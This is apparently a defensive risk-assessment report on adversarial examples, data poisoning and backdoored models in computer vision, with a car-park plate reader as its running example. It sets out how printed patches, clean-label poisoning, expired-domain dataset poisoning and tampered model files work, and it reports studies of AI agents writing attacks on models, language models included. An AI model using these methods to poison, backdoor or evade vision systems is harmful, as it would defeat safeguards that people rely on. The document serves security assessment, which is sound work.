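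An attacker can improve the odds by using several substitutes at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, calculated a camouflage pattern for a car against four detectors with different designs. A change that fools one detector may help another detect the car, so their method adjusts the conflicting gradients until they point in compatible directions. A pattern calculated against two near-identical detectors transferred far worse than patterns calculated against pairs with different designs. In simulation, the full method succeeded about 80% of the time against detectors not used in the calculation.

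Neither experiment covers the example company's case, in which the substitute would be the public detector the company fine-tuned. The company could measure how much protection its fine-tuning gives by calculating a pattern against the public detector and testing it on its own detector.

### From the screen to a printed pattern

A physical attack has four stages in Wei and colleagues' description: calculating the pattern, manufacturing it, photographing it with the target's camera and fooling the model. The attacker controls the first two stages and only part of the third. To prepare for conditions they cannot control, they usually calculate the pattern over many simulated views:

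$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\left[\ell(f(v(x,\delta)),\,y)\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average, and *v* is a randomly chosen view with its own rotation, size and brightness. The attacker chooses the pattern δ that does the most damage on average. This method, called expectation over transformation, makes the attack somewhat weaker in its best view but stronger in the others.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) made such attacks famous with an early demonstration in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving vehicle. That second figure is a rate per frame. Suppose a product needed only one correct reading from ten frames, and it correctly read every frame in which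 the attack failed. If the frames were independent, the attack would succeed in all ten only 19% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would lie between 19% and 85%.

### Losses from distance, angle and printing

Recent experiments measure more carefully where a printed pattern stops working. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven real objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They calculated each patch with white-box access to an image classifier and took about 305 pictures per object. The patches produced the chosen wrong answer in 45% of the pictures overall, but the rate varied widely with the camera's position:

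| Distance from camera | Within 15° of the original angle | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 m | 25% | 20% | No figure |

The 67% result shows that a patch can still work at a steep angle. Distance reduced the success rate more consistently, probably because a distant patch covers fewer pixels. In Yuan and Zhang's computer reconstructions of other scenes, zooming in raised the success rate up to a point. A pattern might therefore work better against a car-park camera that takes a close-up of the plate from six metres than the bottom row suggests.

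The same experiment showed that a common test, pasting a tilted copy of the patch onto a photograph, can overstate how often the patch works. For close, steeply angled views, this method predicted 60% success, but the printed patch succeeded only 0.2% of the time. A company that finds a high success rate in a paper should check whether anyone printed the pattern.

Bagley and colleagues tested their patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of people, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The new patches usually lowered the known detector's confidence more than an older design did. The effect tended to weaken with distance, but it also fluctuated for reasons they could not fully explain. When real people carried the patches, most changes of position or rotation made the patches ineffective.

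Two experiments on model cars had opposite results. Liu and colleagues covered a 1:18 scale car with printed film and photographed it from various angles and distances. The camouflage succeeded 66% of the time against the four detectors used to calculate it and 71 to 73% of the time against two groups of unseen detectors, roughly ten percentage points lower than in simulation. Shrestha and colleagues put flat printed decals on two die-cast vehicles and photographed them from above. None of the 21 attacks within the intended range of heights succeeded.

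Several differences could explain the gap. Liu and colleagues covered the car's surface, while Shrestha and colleagues used a single flat panel and a restricted range of colours. Liu and colleagues also counted a success whenever a detector's confidence fell below 50%. A driver who can alter only a strip around the number plate can change much less of the car's appearance than one who can camouflage the whole body, so the 71 to 73% would be a poor starting estimate for the printed rim.

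Zero successes in 21 independent trials would put the 95% upper limit for the true success rate at 13.3%, because a higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues had obtained 12.1% in simulation, which is below that limit, so the test result is consistent with either a weak attack or a useless one. The 21 pairs of pictures came from only seven camera positions, so they provide less information than 21 independent trials would.

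| Experiment | Object and pattern | Attacker's knowledge | Physical success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | Real stop sign with stickers | White-box | 100% of laboratory pictures, 84.8% of frames from a moving vehicle |
| Yuan and Zhang | Seven real objects with printed patches | White-box | 45% of pictures |
| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 model car covered in printed film | White-box for four detectors, none of the others | 66% on the four, 71 to 73% on the others |
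| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast vehicles with flat decals | White-box | 0 of 21 |

### Comparing a pattern with a plain sticker

Any object stuck on a car may confuse a detector, even if its pattern wasn't calculated to do so. Shrestha and colleagues therefore repeated their simulated attacks with ordinary decals of the same size. Across four vehicle detectors, the calculated decals succeeded 3 to 7% of the time and the ordinary ones 1 to 5%. For one detector the rates were 5.3% and 4.9%, so calculating the pattern made almost no difference. The difference was much larger for some models that mark which pixels belong to a vehicle.

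If plain tape around a plate spoils nearly as many readings as a calculated rim, the attack needs no skill and many more drivers could attempt it. The car-park company can test this cheaply by photographing the same plates with nothing added, with plain tape and with a calculated rim.

### Poisoning through false labels

In label flipping, the attacker gives a training picture the wrong label without changing the picture. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that modern neural networks tolerate large amounts of random label noise, but that even tiny amounts of deliberately chosen false data can produce targeted mistakes. The attacker's errors are more effective because they all push the model in the same direction, unlike random ones.

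The poisoned share of the whole dataset can therefore be a misleading measure. Suppose a dishonest operator adds 50 false corrections to a monthly batch of 5,000. That is only 1% of the batch, but if all 50 show one friend's car, they may be the only pictures of that car in it. A plate reader has some protection because it reads characters one by one and learns what an 8 looks like from thousands of correctly labeled pictures. To misread the 8 on that car alone, it would have to learn to link the error to something else distinctive in the picture, such as a sticker.

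In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a distinctive feature, called a trigger, to some training pictures and labels them all with the answer they want. Because the trigger reliably predicts that label, the model learns to rely on it. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier attacks on models trained on pictures with captions. When the attacker could choose both the pictures and the captions, the attack often succeeded with 0.01% of the data altered, or 300 examples in a dataset of 3 million.

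### Poisoning with correct labels

An attacker who cannot choose the labels has to prepare the images much more carefully. One clean-label method, feature collision, exploits the fact that a neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, before it decides on an answer. The attacker solves:

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \|g(x)-g(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

Here *g* produces the features, *x_t* is the target picture the attacker wants misclassified, and *x_b* is an ordinary, correctly labelled picture whose label differs from the target's. The first term pulls the poisoned picture's features towards those of the target. The second keeps its appearance close to the ordinary picture, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A person who checks the label sees nothing wrong, but training on the picture teaches the model to give the target the wrong label.

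Early papers reported high success rates for such attacks. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) recreated four of the experiments, confirmed success rates of 69 to 92%, and then changed one condition at a time. Common training practices, such as randomly flipping and cropping the pictures, cut the success rate of one method, feature collision, from 92% to 51% and that of another, convex polytope, from 88% to 19%. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time when the target picture was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for. Some pictures meant to look clean were distorted enough for a person to notice.

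They then tested six methods under the same rules, with a limit on visible changes to the pictures. Each result below is an average over 100 trials. In the fine-tuning tests, they took a model that had already learned general features from clean pictures and trained only its final layer on 2,500 small photographs, 25 (1%) of them poisoned. For the last column, they trained a whole model from scratch with 500 poisoned pictures in the training data.

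| Method | Recreated original test | Fine-tuning, attacker has the model | Fine-tuning, attacker has a different model | Training from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | Not recreated | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | Not recreated | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
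| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The drop from 85% to 8.5% for bullseye polytope is the most useful result for the example company, which also fine-tunes a model someone else trained. An attacker who has the same starting model has a large advantage over one who must guess it. If the company leaves most of the public detector unchanged when it fine-tunes, anyone who identifies that detector comes close to the 85% case. The attacker has less of an advantage if fine-tuning changes the whole model or the company keeps its choice of detector private.

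The low figures for backdoors don't apply to the dishonest operator. Every method in the table leaves the labels correct, which makes the attack harder, but the operator can choose the labels. The figures apply better to a driver who supplies pictures only by driving past a camera. That driver would have a harder time than the attacker in the experiments, who could adjust individual pixels of the training pictures, because the driver can change only the car.

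Schwarzschild and colleagues also warn against comparing attacks by the percentage of data altered. When they held that percentage at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates did not consistently rise or fall. A risk register should therefore record the number of altered examples, the size of the dataset, and what control the attacker had over the labels.

### Tampered models

Someone who publishes a corrupted model runs the whole training process, so they do not need to insert examples into another company's data. They can check that the backdoor works before release, and the share of altered data matters little because they can use as many triggered pictures as they like. The difficulty is persuading people to download the file or replacing one they already trust.

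A buyer's own fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor but won't necessarily remove it. If the trigger never appears in the company's photographs, training on them never penalises the model for responding to it. The outcome depends on how much of the model the company retrains and for how long. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues doesn't test this, because its starting models were clean and the poison was introduced during fine-tuning.

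The attacker's choice of trigger also limits the harm. A stranger who corrupts a general plate detector may be able to make it miss plates near a certain symbol. To make the system output a specific exempt plate number, they would have to corrupt the second model, which reads the characters. The example company's inventory should list the origin of both model files, since checking only the detector would miss a corrupted character reader.

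### Pictures collected from the web

Poisoning can begin even earlier, in the pictures used to train a public model. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads their own copy of the pictures. Carlini and colleagues found that some of the domain names in these lists had expired. Anyone could buy one of these domains and serve different pictures from the old addresses, while the captions in the list stayed the same.

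"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated the cost of the attack for ten datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the pictures in a dataset such as LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures. To test whether this was enough, the researchers simulated an attack on their own copy and trained a model on it. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. When the goal was to make a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen image as obscene, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

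The $60 and the 60% come from different attacks. The cheapest domains hold pictures with all sorts of captions, but the attacker needs captions that suit the target. For the training experiments, Carlini and colleagues therefore selected suitable pictures from domains that would cost $1,000 in total, which one determined person could still afford.

Such an attack is more of a background risk than a direct threat to the car-park company. The experiment changed the answer for a particular image in a model that matches pictures with text. An attacker who wanted free parking would have to predict which datasets the maker of a plate detector would use, and the damage would have to survive the later training. Smaller and older datasets are more exposed in that more of their pictures are on expired domains. The share was 6.5% in a 2010 dataset of faces, compared with 0.3% in a large English-language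 dataset from 2022.

A dataset's publisher can guard against this with little effort by including a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from each file, so that the user's software can reject any picture whose code has changed. Six of the ten datasets added such checks after the researchers warned their maintainers. The same method protects a downloaded model file against later replacement, but not if the original was already corrupt.

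### AI agents that write attacks

Most of these attacks take programming skill, so an AI agent that can program makes them available to more people. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this for computer vision. It includes 51 implementations of published defences against adversarial examples and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent received the code and 1,000 pictures and had to alter the pictures within a fixed limit. The agent succeeded if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its original level.

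The best agents at the time defeated 18 of the 24 exercises and 11 of the 51 research defences, at a cost of about 50 cents to less than four dollars per defence. Carlini and colleagues broke the task into steps and tracked the agent that did best on research code. It got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, calculated a gradient for 22, succeeded with a simple one-step attack on 13, and succeeded with the full attack on 11. Most of the failures therefore came from awkward or outdated code. No agent defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library.

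That pattern makes the 2025 result a poor forecast for 2026. AI agents have since become much better at this kind of programming, so the current success rate is probably higher. The agents also faced a harder task than a small company's attacker would, because they had to defeat models that researchers had specially protected. Many products have no such protection, and ready-made libraries already contain attacks on ordinary models.

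Newer experiments outside computer vision suggest the same. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly proposed, programmed and tested white-box attacks on language models without human help. The resulting algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested whether agents could use a security update for conventional software to work out how to attack the unpatched version. The three agents found an input that triggered a flaw in 64 to 88% of tasks. Turning that input into a working exploit was much harder. The best agent succeeded 20% of the time, and the other two 6% and 0%.

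A sensible risk estimate assumes that an attacker's lack of expertise offers little protection. If an agent can write missing attack code in an afternoon, Yamaguchi's lower ease-of-use factor of 0.7 should rise to 0.9, the value used for ready-made attacks, which raises the estimate for the harder methods by 29%. Even with an agent's help, the commuter still has to obtain a suitable substitute model, print the pattern and drive into the car park with it, and the stranger has to get someone to download a corrupted file.

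### The dispute over attackers' abilities

Researchers disagree about how much power an experiment should give the attacker. Kevin Eykholt, who had earlier led the stop-sign experiment, and his colleagues argue that most papers give far too much. In their view, researchers skip the steps an attacker must complete before fooling the model, such as gaining access and testing the attack unnoticed. Ordinary security measures might stop an attacker at any of those steps.

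Their main example is an attack on software that looks for staff snooping in hospital records. The attacker was a doctor or nurse who had somehow obtained the detection model. In one version, the attacker also knew 30% of the week's record requests, which Eykholt and colleagues calculate as 24,749 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know roughly 140 requests. Someone with enough access to learn the rest could probably bypass the detection software altogether.

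One reason to assume a powerful attacker is that researchers have repeatedly announced defences that seemed to work only because the test attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. An engineer who leaves with the model file also has white-box access, and a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. On this view, it makes sense to test a defence against the strongest attacker and let the company decide afterwards whether such an attacker exists.

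Both positions are reasonable, because someone choosing a defence needs to know whether it would survive a capable attacker, while someone estimating risk needs to know whether that attacker could get the necessary access. A company misjudges its risk if it treats a white-box success rate as the chance that an ordinary customer would succeed. This mistake is easy to make because white-box results are common. In a summary table in *Safety in Embodied AI*, 20 of the 29 attacks on visual systems assume white-box access.

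A failed attack can also mislead, by making a model look safer than it is. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' simulated tests, a decal succeeded only 0.5% of the time against a particular model, about the same as an ordinary decal. The researchers then found that their calculation had gone wrong, and a corrected version reached 5.9%. A company that tries one attack on its own product and fails has learned something about that attack, but a more skilled or patient attacker might do better.

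### Putting laboratory results into an assessment

Experiments are best at establishing what an attack requires. For each threat model, the company can list the knowledge, access and materials that the closest experiment gave the attacker, and mark which of these its own attacker would have. The departing engineer has the model but may no longer be able to alter the training data. The site operator can change labels without knowing anything about the model. The commuter has a car, a printer and a public plate reader, so the white-box success rates for printed patterns are too high for this attacker, and the transfer results are a closer match.

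The company can then enter this model-level rate in its attack tree for the whole product. Tests on commercial cars have found lower success rates than those measured in the laboratory. If the company's situation falls between two experiments, the company should use both rates as a range.

Laboratory experiments don't measure how often people attempt these attacks, so that estimate has to come from other evidence. The experiments don't involve real attackers, such as fare-dodgers. Researchers also choose attacks because they are new or technically interesting, so the number of papers about an attack doesn't indicate how often it is used. Carlini and colleagues were unusual in checking for real use. They searched two web datasets for images that had changed after the domain hosting them changed owners, and found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack they had shown to be affordable.

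## Tests on vision products already in use

Laboratory tests usually measure only the model's output, but a test on a finished product can count failures a customer would notice, such as a missing dashboard warning or a car that never appears in a log. Researchers have run few product tests, partly because they have to buy, borrow or rent the product and usually cannot see its software. The most careful tests have been on cars that read traffic signs. In 2026, a security researcher and a motoring channel tested adversarial patterns against roadside cameras that record passing vehicles. These cameras are much more like the example company's product, but there is much less published evidence about them.

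### Thirty attacks on four cars

Many new cars use a windscreen camera to recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks could stop the display from working. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs (one did both), which gave five functions to attack.

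The researchers chose three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a detector. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. On the original models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE worked about as well as published, and SIB worked better (84.5%, compared with the published 60.5%).

For these transfer attacks, the team calculated each pattern using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, as substitute models. Three attacks, two substitute models and five functions gave 30 combinations. The team tested each combination by driving towards the sign three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather. An attack succeeded only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

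All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The stickers rarely changed that:

| Attack | Average transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks worked against the stop-sign function of the same car in all three runs. That car's speed-limit function resisted every attack, as did the other car's stop-sign function. The published rates poorly predicted which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, and its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car, but it failed in every test. RP2 had the lowest rate but achieved one of the two successes.

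Every combination of pattern and product either worked all three times or failed all three times. The 6.67% is therefore better understood as the chance that a pattern suits a product than as the chance that it works on a given day. Suppose 15 drivers each try a different pattern on 100 visits to a car park. If each visit had a separate 6.67% chance of success, each driver would park free about seven times. If success depends on the pattern instead, one driver might park free 100 times and the other 14 never. The total is the same, but the 14 would soon give up, while the successful driver would have good reason to continue.

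Three runs are too few to settle any single combination, because an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three about once in 16 times. The 28 failures are stronger evidence together, although they came from only four cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts all sales by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four.

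### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suggest that the low success rate may be largely due to the cars' memory. To test this, they parked each car facing a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, and hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign in every trial. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

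When a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign is harder because a single detection is enough for the car to display it. The attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. Memory also makes it easier to get the car to display a fake sign, which needs to fool the car only once.

In a simplified case, suppose there are ten such moments and an attack has an independent 0.9 chance of working at each. The chances of hiding a real sign and of making the car display a fake one are:

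$$P(\text{hide})=0.9^{10}\approx 0.35 \qquad P(\text{fake})=1-0.1^{10}\approx 0.9999999999$$

The difference matters even more for weak attacks. With a 0.2 chance of success at each moment, hiding the sign would work about once in ten million approaches, but a fake sign would work 89% of the time.

Like neighbouring video frames of the stickered stop sign, these moments are not really independent, so the true chance of hiding a sign in this example is between 35% and 90%.

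Memory cannot explain all the results, because the only car without it also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the one car that the stickers fooled had memory. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the software, so they do not know why that car was vulnerable or why only its stop-sign function failed.

### The researchers' measure of success

Wang and colleagues turned the same reasoning into two formulas, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for "appearing" attacks, which use fake signs. They divide the approach to the sign into *n* bands of distance and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each band:

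$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Here *f* is the success rate in a band, *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect an unaltered sign, *v* is the car's speed, and *t* is the shortest time the sign must be in view for the car to memorise it. Dividing *d* by *vt* gives the number of moments at which the car could memorise the sign, and the exponent divides these moments equally among the bands. With ten moments and a success rate of 0.9 in every band, the formulas give the same answers as the simplified case.

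SysHA depends heavily on *t*, which only the manufacturers know. A car at 25 mph covers 30 metres in about 2.7 seconds. If an attack works in 90% of frames throughout, SysHA is 75% when *t* is one second, 32% when it is a quarter of a second, and 0.35% when it is a twentieth. The experiments established only that one second is long enough. The researchers therefore averaged SysHA over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

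The researchers then printed the attacks on stop signs, filmed them outdoors and ran public detectors on the footage. The table compares SysHA with the usual measure, which is the average share of frames in which the attack hid the sign.

| Attack | White-box, average of frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer to six detectors, average of frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
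| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail overall if it fails at one distance. The white-box version of RP2 worked in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Fake signs did much better, with SIB's fake stop sign reaching a SysAA of 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% in transfer tests. The team calculated these figures and did not show fake signs to the four cars.

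Much of the fall from 51.6% to 6.67% may come from what the researchers counted. The original papers reported averages over frames from public models, while the car tests counted whole approaches to a sign. For whole approaches, the formula gives an average transfer success of 12.6% on stop signs. In the car tests, the stop-sign attacks succeeded in two of 12 combinations, or 17%, so there is little evidence that the cars' stop-sign detectors were harder to fool than public ones. The cars did better on speed limit signs, where the attacks failed in all 18 combinations.

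Speed may also have affected the car tests. According to the formula, a car at 5 mph has five times as many chances to detect a sign as one at 25 mph, so the stickers might work better on a road than they did on the rooftop. Cars also enter car parks slowly, which gives a plate camera more chances to get a good picture.

The product's rules determine whether those extra pictures help. Suppose a camera takes ten photographs of an arriving car, and an attack has an independent 60% chance of working on each. If the software records an arrival when any photograph shows a plate, hiding the plate works only 0.6% of the time. If it accepts a plate number that appears in at least six photographs, an attack that produces the same false number each time works 63% of the time. If it waives the fee when any photograph matches an exempt plate, impersonating that plate works more than 99.9% of the time.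 The company can reduce this last risk by changing a few lines of code, without retraining the model.

### An earlier test on a production car

Engineers at Harman International, which makes car electronics, got a more alarming result several years earlier. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) made speed limit signs that a person could read correctly but a car would misread. They calculated the patterns on their own classifier, trained on German signs, and used only shades of grey so that the changes might pass for wear or sun damage.

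The engineers could see only the final output of the car's system, and at first they expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer to it. But they report that the signs consistently fooled the commercial system of a real car in drive-by tests.

This is consistent with the 18 failures against speed-limit functions, because Wang and colleagues tried to make signs disappear, while Morgulis and colleagues tried to make the car read the wrong number. The car's memory affects a misreading differently from a disappearance. Wang and colleagues point out that if the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work when the sign is farthest away. If later readings replace earlier ones, it has to work when the sign is closest. The attacker may therefore need to succeed at only one distance. The two teams also tested different cars several years apart.

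The Harman test is good evidence that a transfer attack can work on a product in ordinary driving. It covered only one car's system, so it provides little evidence of how many products were vulnerable and none about current products.

A misread number is also the more relevant comparison for a car-park company, because a plate that reads as another valid number leaves a record that looks normal. If a driver makes the plate disappear instead, the software may be able to detect the gap.

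### Patterns aimed at Flock cameras

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that read number plates for thousands of American communities. Their software also records features such as a vehicle's make, colour and roof rack. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen presented his project noRecognition, which uses patterns on clothing and car wraps to try to confuse such cameras.

Most of Swearingen's testing was digital. He ran 31.7 million tests against 11 computer-vision models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He told the magazine that he had beaten every model he tested but was still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once, the same transfer problem that the sign researchers faced.

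According to rawveg's blog post *The Camouflage Hoodie* (2026), Swearingen took apart the model file shipped on Flock cameras. This gave him white-box access to the file, which the attackers in the car tests did not have. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of the project's research, reports simulated tests on a person detector that Swearingen extracted from deployed surveillance cameras. Clothing that covered the whole body prevented detection in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7%. At that rate, if a person appeared in ten independent frames and one detection were enough to record them, the clothing would succeed only 0.8% of the time.

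Like the decal experiment by Shrestha and colleagues, the project's scoring method compares each pattern with a plain control of the same size, in this case black clothing.

For the first public test, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen and the motoring channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Bitdefender, a security company, reports that the camera was live and recorded the car, but that its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective," but Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* notes that this was a single test, and Donut Media had not yet released its video.

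The video, released in September, made the wrap look much less practical. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* reports that the system was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car with the body wrapped, and the pattern sometimes seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows as well. According to Swearingen, the camera does not save a photograph when its confidence is below 75%.

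| Test | Target | Result | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing in simulation | Person detector taken from deployed cameras | Often failed to detect a person | 148 of 240 |
| Wrapped Yaris at DEF CON | Flock camera | Filmed the car but did not classify it as one | None; a single test |
| Donut Media, body wrapped | Flock camera | Detected the car | None |
| Donut Media, body and windows wrapped | Flock camera | Did not trigger | None |

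The DEF CON and Donut Media accounts may overlap. TechSpot reported in August that Donut Media would release a video of the DEF CON test, so a company should not count the two accounts as independent successes.

Vehicle detection failed, but none of these accounts shows the system misreading a plate because of the wrap. A product that looks for a plate only after detecting a vehicle would still get no reading if it missed the vehicle. A car park could detect arrivals without the camera by using a wire loop under the entrance lane, which senses a car's metal regardless of its paintwork. If the loop registers an arrival and the camera does not, the software can send the case to a person.

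A single missed car is also weak evidence when nobody knows how often the camera misses ordinary ones. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that the town of Roseville, California, reported that only 29% of plate readings were correct. Plate reading is a different task from vehicle detection, and one town's figure may not apply elsewhere. Still, a convincing test would include many passes by the unwrapped car under the same conditions.

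Neither Carscoops report contains a reply from Flock. A reply could have established which software version the camera was running, whether its settings were typical, and whether the company had seen the same failure.

### Model files inside cameras

Swearingen's use of a model file from Flock's cameras matters to any company that installs its model on customers' premises. The security firm HiddenLayer extracted the files behind the person detector on a Wyze home camera. An attacker who can do the same does not have to guess which public model the company started from.

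The example company should therefore check where its plate reader runs. If the models stay on a server, the commuter probably has to rely on a transfer attack. If every camera contains a readable copy of the models, someone who steals or buys a camera can prepare a white-box attack. Encrypting the models makes this harder, but the camera still has to decrypt them to run them.

An attacker with white-box access still faces other obstacles. RAND, a US research organisation, studied whether adversarial attacks are feasible in military operations. In many of its experiments, it gave the attacker the best case, with full knowledge of the model and digital control of the image, to study the operational difficulties that remained. The wrapped Yaris is a civilian example. Its designers knew a great deal about the camera's software, but they still had to fit the wrap and cover the windows. They also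 had to pay for the wrap, and a driver has cheaper ways to avoid a parking fee. The car was so conspicuous that any attendant would remember it.

### Patterns for sale

People can already buy adversarial clothing. Swearingen's crowdfunding campaign offered neck gaiters, T-shirts, sweatshirts, stickers and patches. By 4 September 2026, according to rawveg, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103, an average of about $171 each. Fast Company Middle East does not mention a car wrap in its description of the product range.

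Other designs are meant to add false records to a plate reader. *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*, published by Tom's Guide, describes clothes printed with imitation number plates, which the designer Kate Rose introduced at an earlier DEF CON. Like a fake road sign, such a shirt works if the camera is fooled just once. In a car park, it might create a false arrival, but it would not hide the wearer's car. The journalist Benn Jordan has demonstrated a subtler approach, a clear plate sticker that Carscoops describes as readable to people but confusing to plate-reading software. The sticker would be a more relevant threat to the example company than a full car wrap.

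Sales show that people want these products, but not that the products work. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) raises the concern that adversarial clothing is mostly "security theater" and argues that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (2026), Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues evaluated disguises in real life and found that digital attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

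Most people who buy these patterns may not be trying to avoid parking fees. Schappert (2026), in *Fighting Flock*, attributes the experiments to a backlash against surveillance. The patterns could still appear in front of a car-park camera, because a driver who puts a sticker on a car to avoid police cameras will not remove it to go shopping. The company's threat model should therefore include people who object to being recorded, even if they intend to pay.

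An attacker who buys a ready-made pattern also doesn't need programming skill. But the company can buy one too, and testing a popular product on its own cameras would cost little and be more informative than the seller's claims. The results might not cover every buyer's pattern, because noRecognition planned a separate one for each buyer and kept its strongest patterns off the internet.

### From someone else's product to the company's own

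Product tests are the most direct evidence for an attack's chance of success in the expected-loss formula, because they include the memory, thresholds and rules that laboratory tests often omit. Their main weakness is that they cover few products. The six discussed here are four recent cars, one older car system and one make of roadside camera. None is a car-park system.

It is also hard to tell whether a result applies to a particular product today. Wang and colleagues named five possible car models but did not disclose which four they tested, or which one was vulnerable. They withheld these details under an agreement with the manufacturers, whom they had told about the flaws. This gave the manufacturers a chance to fix the flaws, but buyers cannot check whether a particular car has the problem. Even when a product is named, a software update might remove a weakness, or introduce one by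 replacing a detector that resisted the attack.

For these reasons, the company should not enter 6.67% in its risk register as the success rate for a printed rim. The figure is more useful as a warning that the rate from a laboratory transfer test may be several times too high for a whole product. The two attacks that worked every time are a reason to keep the upper end of the range well above zero.

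The company can get a better figure by testing its own cameras. The car researchers needed a little over two hours for 42 passes, or about three minutes each. At that pace, 30 passes with an ordinary plate, 30 with plain tape around it and 30 with a calculated rim would take about four and a half hours. If the rim never worked in 30 independent passes, the 95% upper limit for its success rate would be about 10%, compared with 63% after three passes without a success. The limit would apply only to that rim, in those conditions, on that version of the software. The company should record the version number with the result, and repeat at least part of the test when monthly retraining changes the model.

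## Recorded attacks and what their scarcity shows

A test on the company's own cameras can estimate whether a pattern works, but the expected-loss formula also needs the number of attempts per year, which records of real attacks might help estimate. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, is a good starting point because it separates incidents from exercises, which are mostly tests and demonstrations by researchers. Its first 47 case studies include 14 incidents and 33 exercises. Five of the incidents involve computer vision, and in one of those the intruders were also researchers.

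### Fraud against face checks

The most expensive case began in 2018, when two people in China set out to defeat the face check on a Shanghai tax system. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS records, lists the steps. The pair bought identity details and sharp face photographs on an online black market and registered tax accounts in the victims' names. They then bought cheap modified phones and software that turns a photograph into a video with blinking eyes. A virtual camera app sent this video to the face check instead of the phone's live camera feed. Once inside, they sent invoices from a shell company and collected $77 million.

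This was evasion without an adversarial example, and the pair could buy every part of it.

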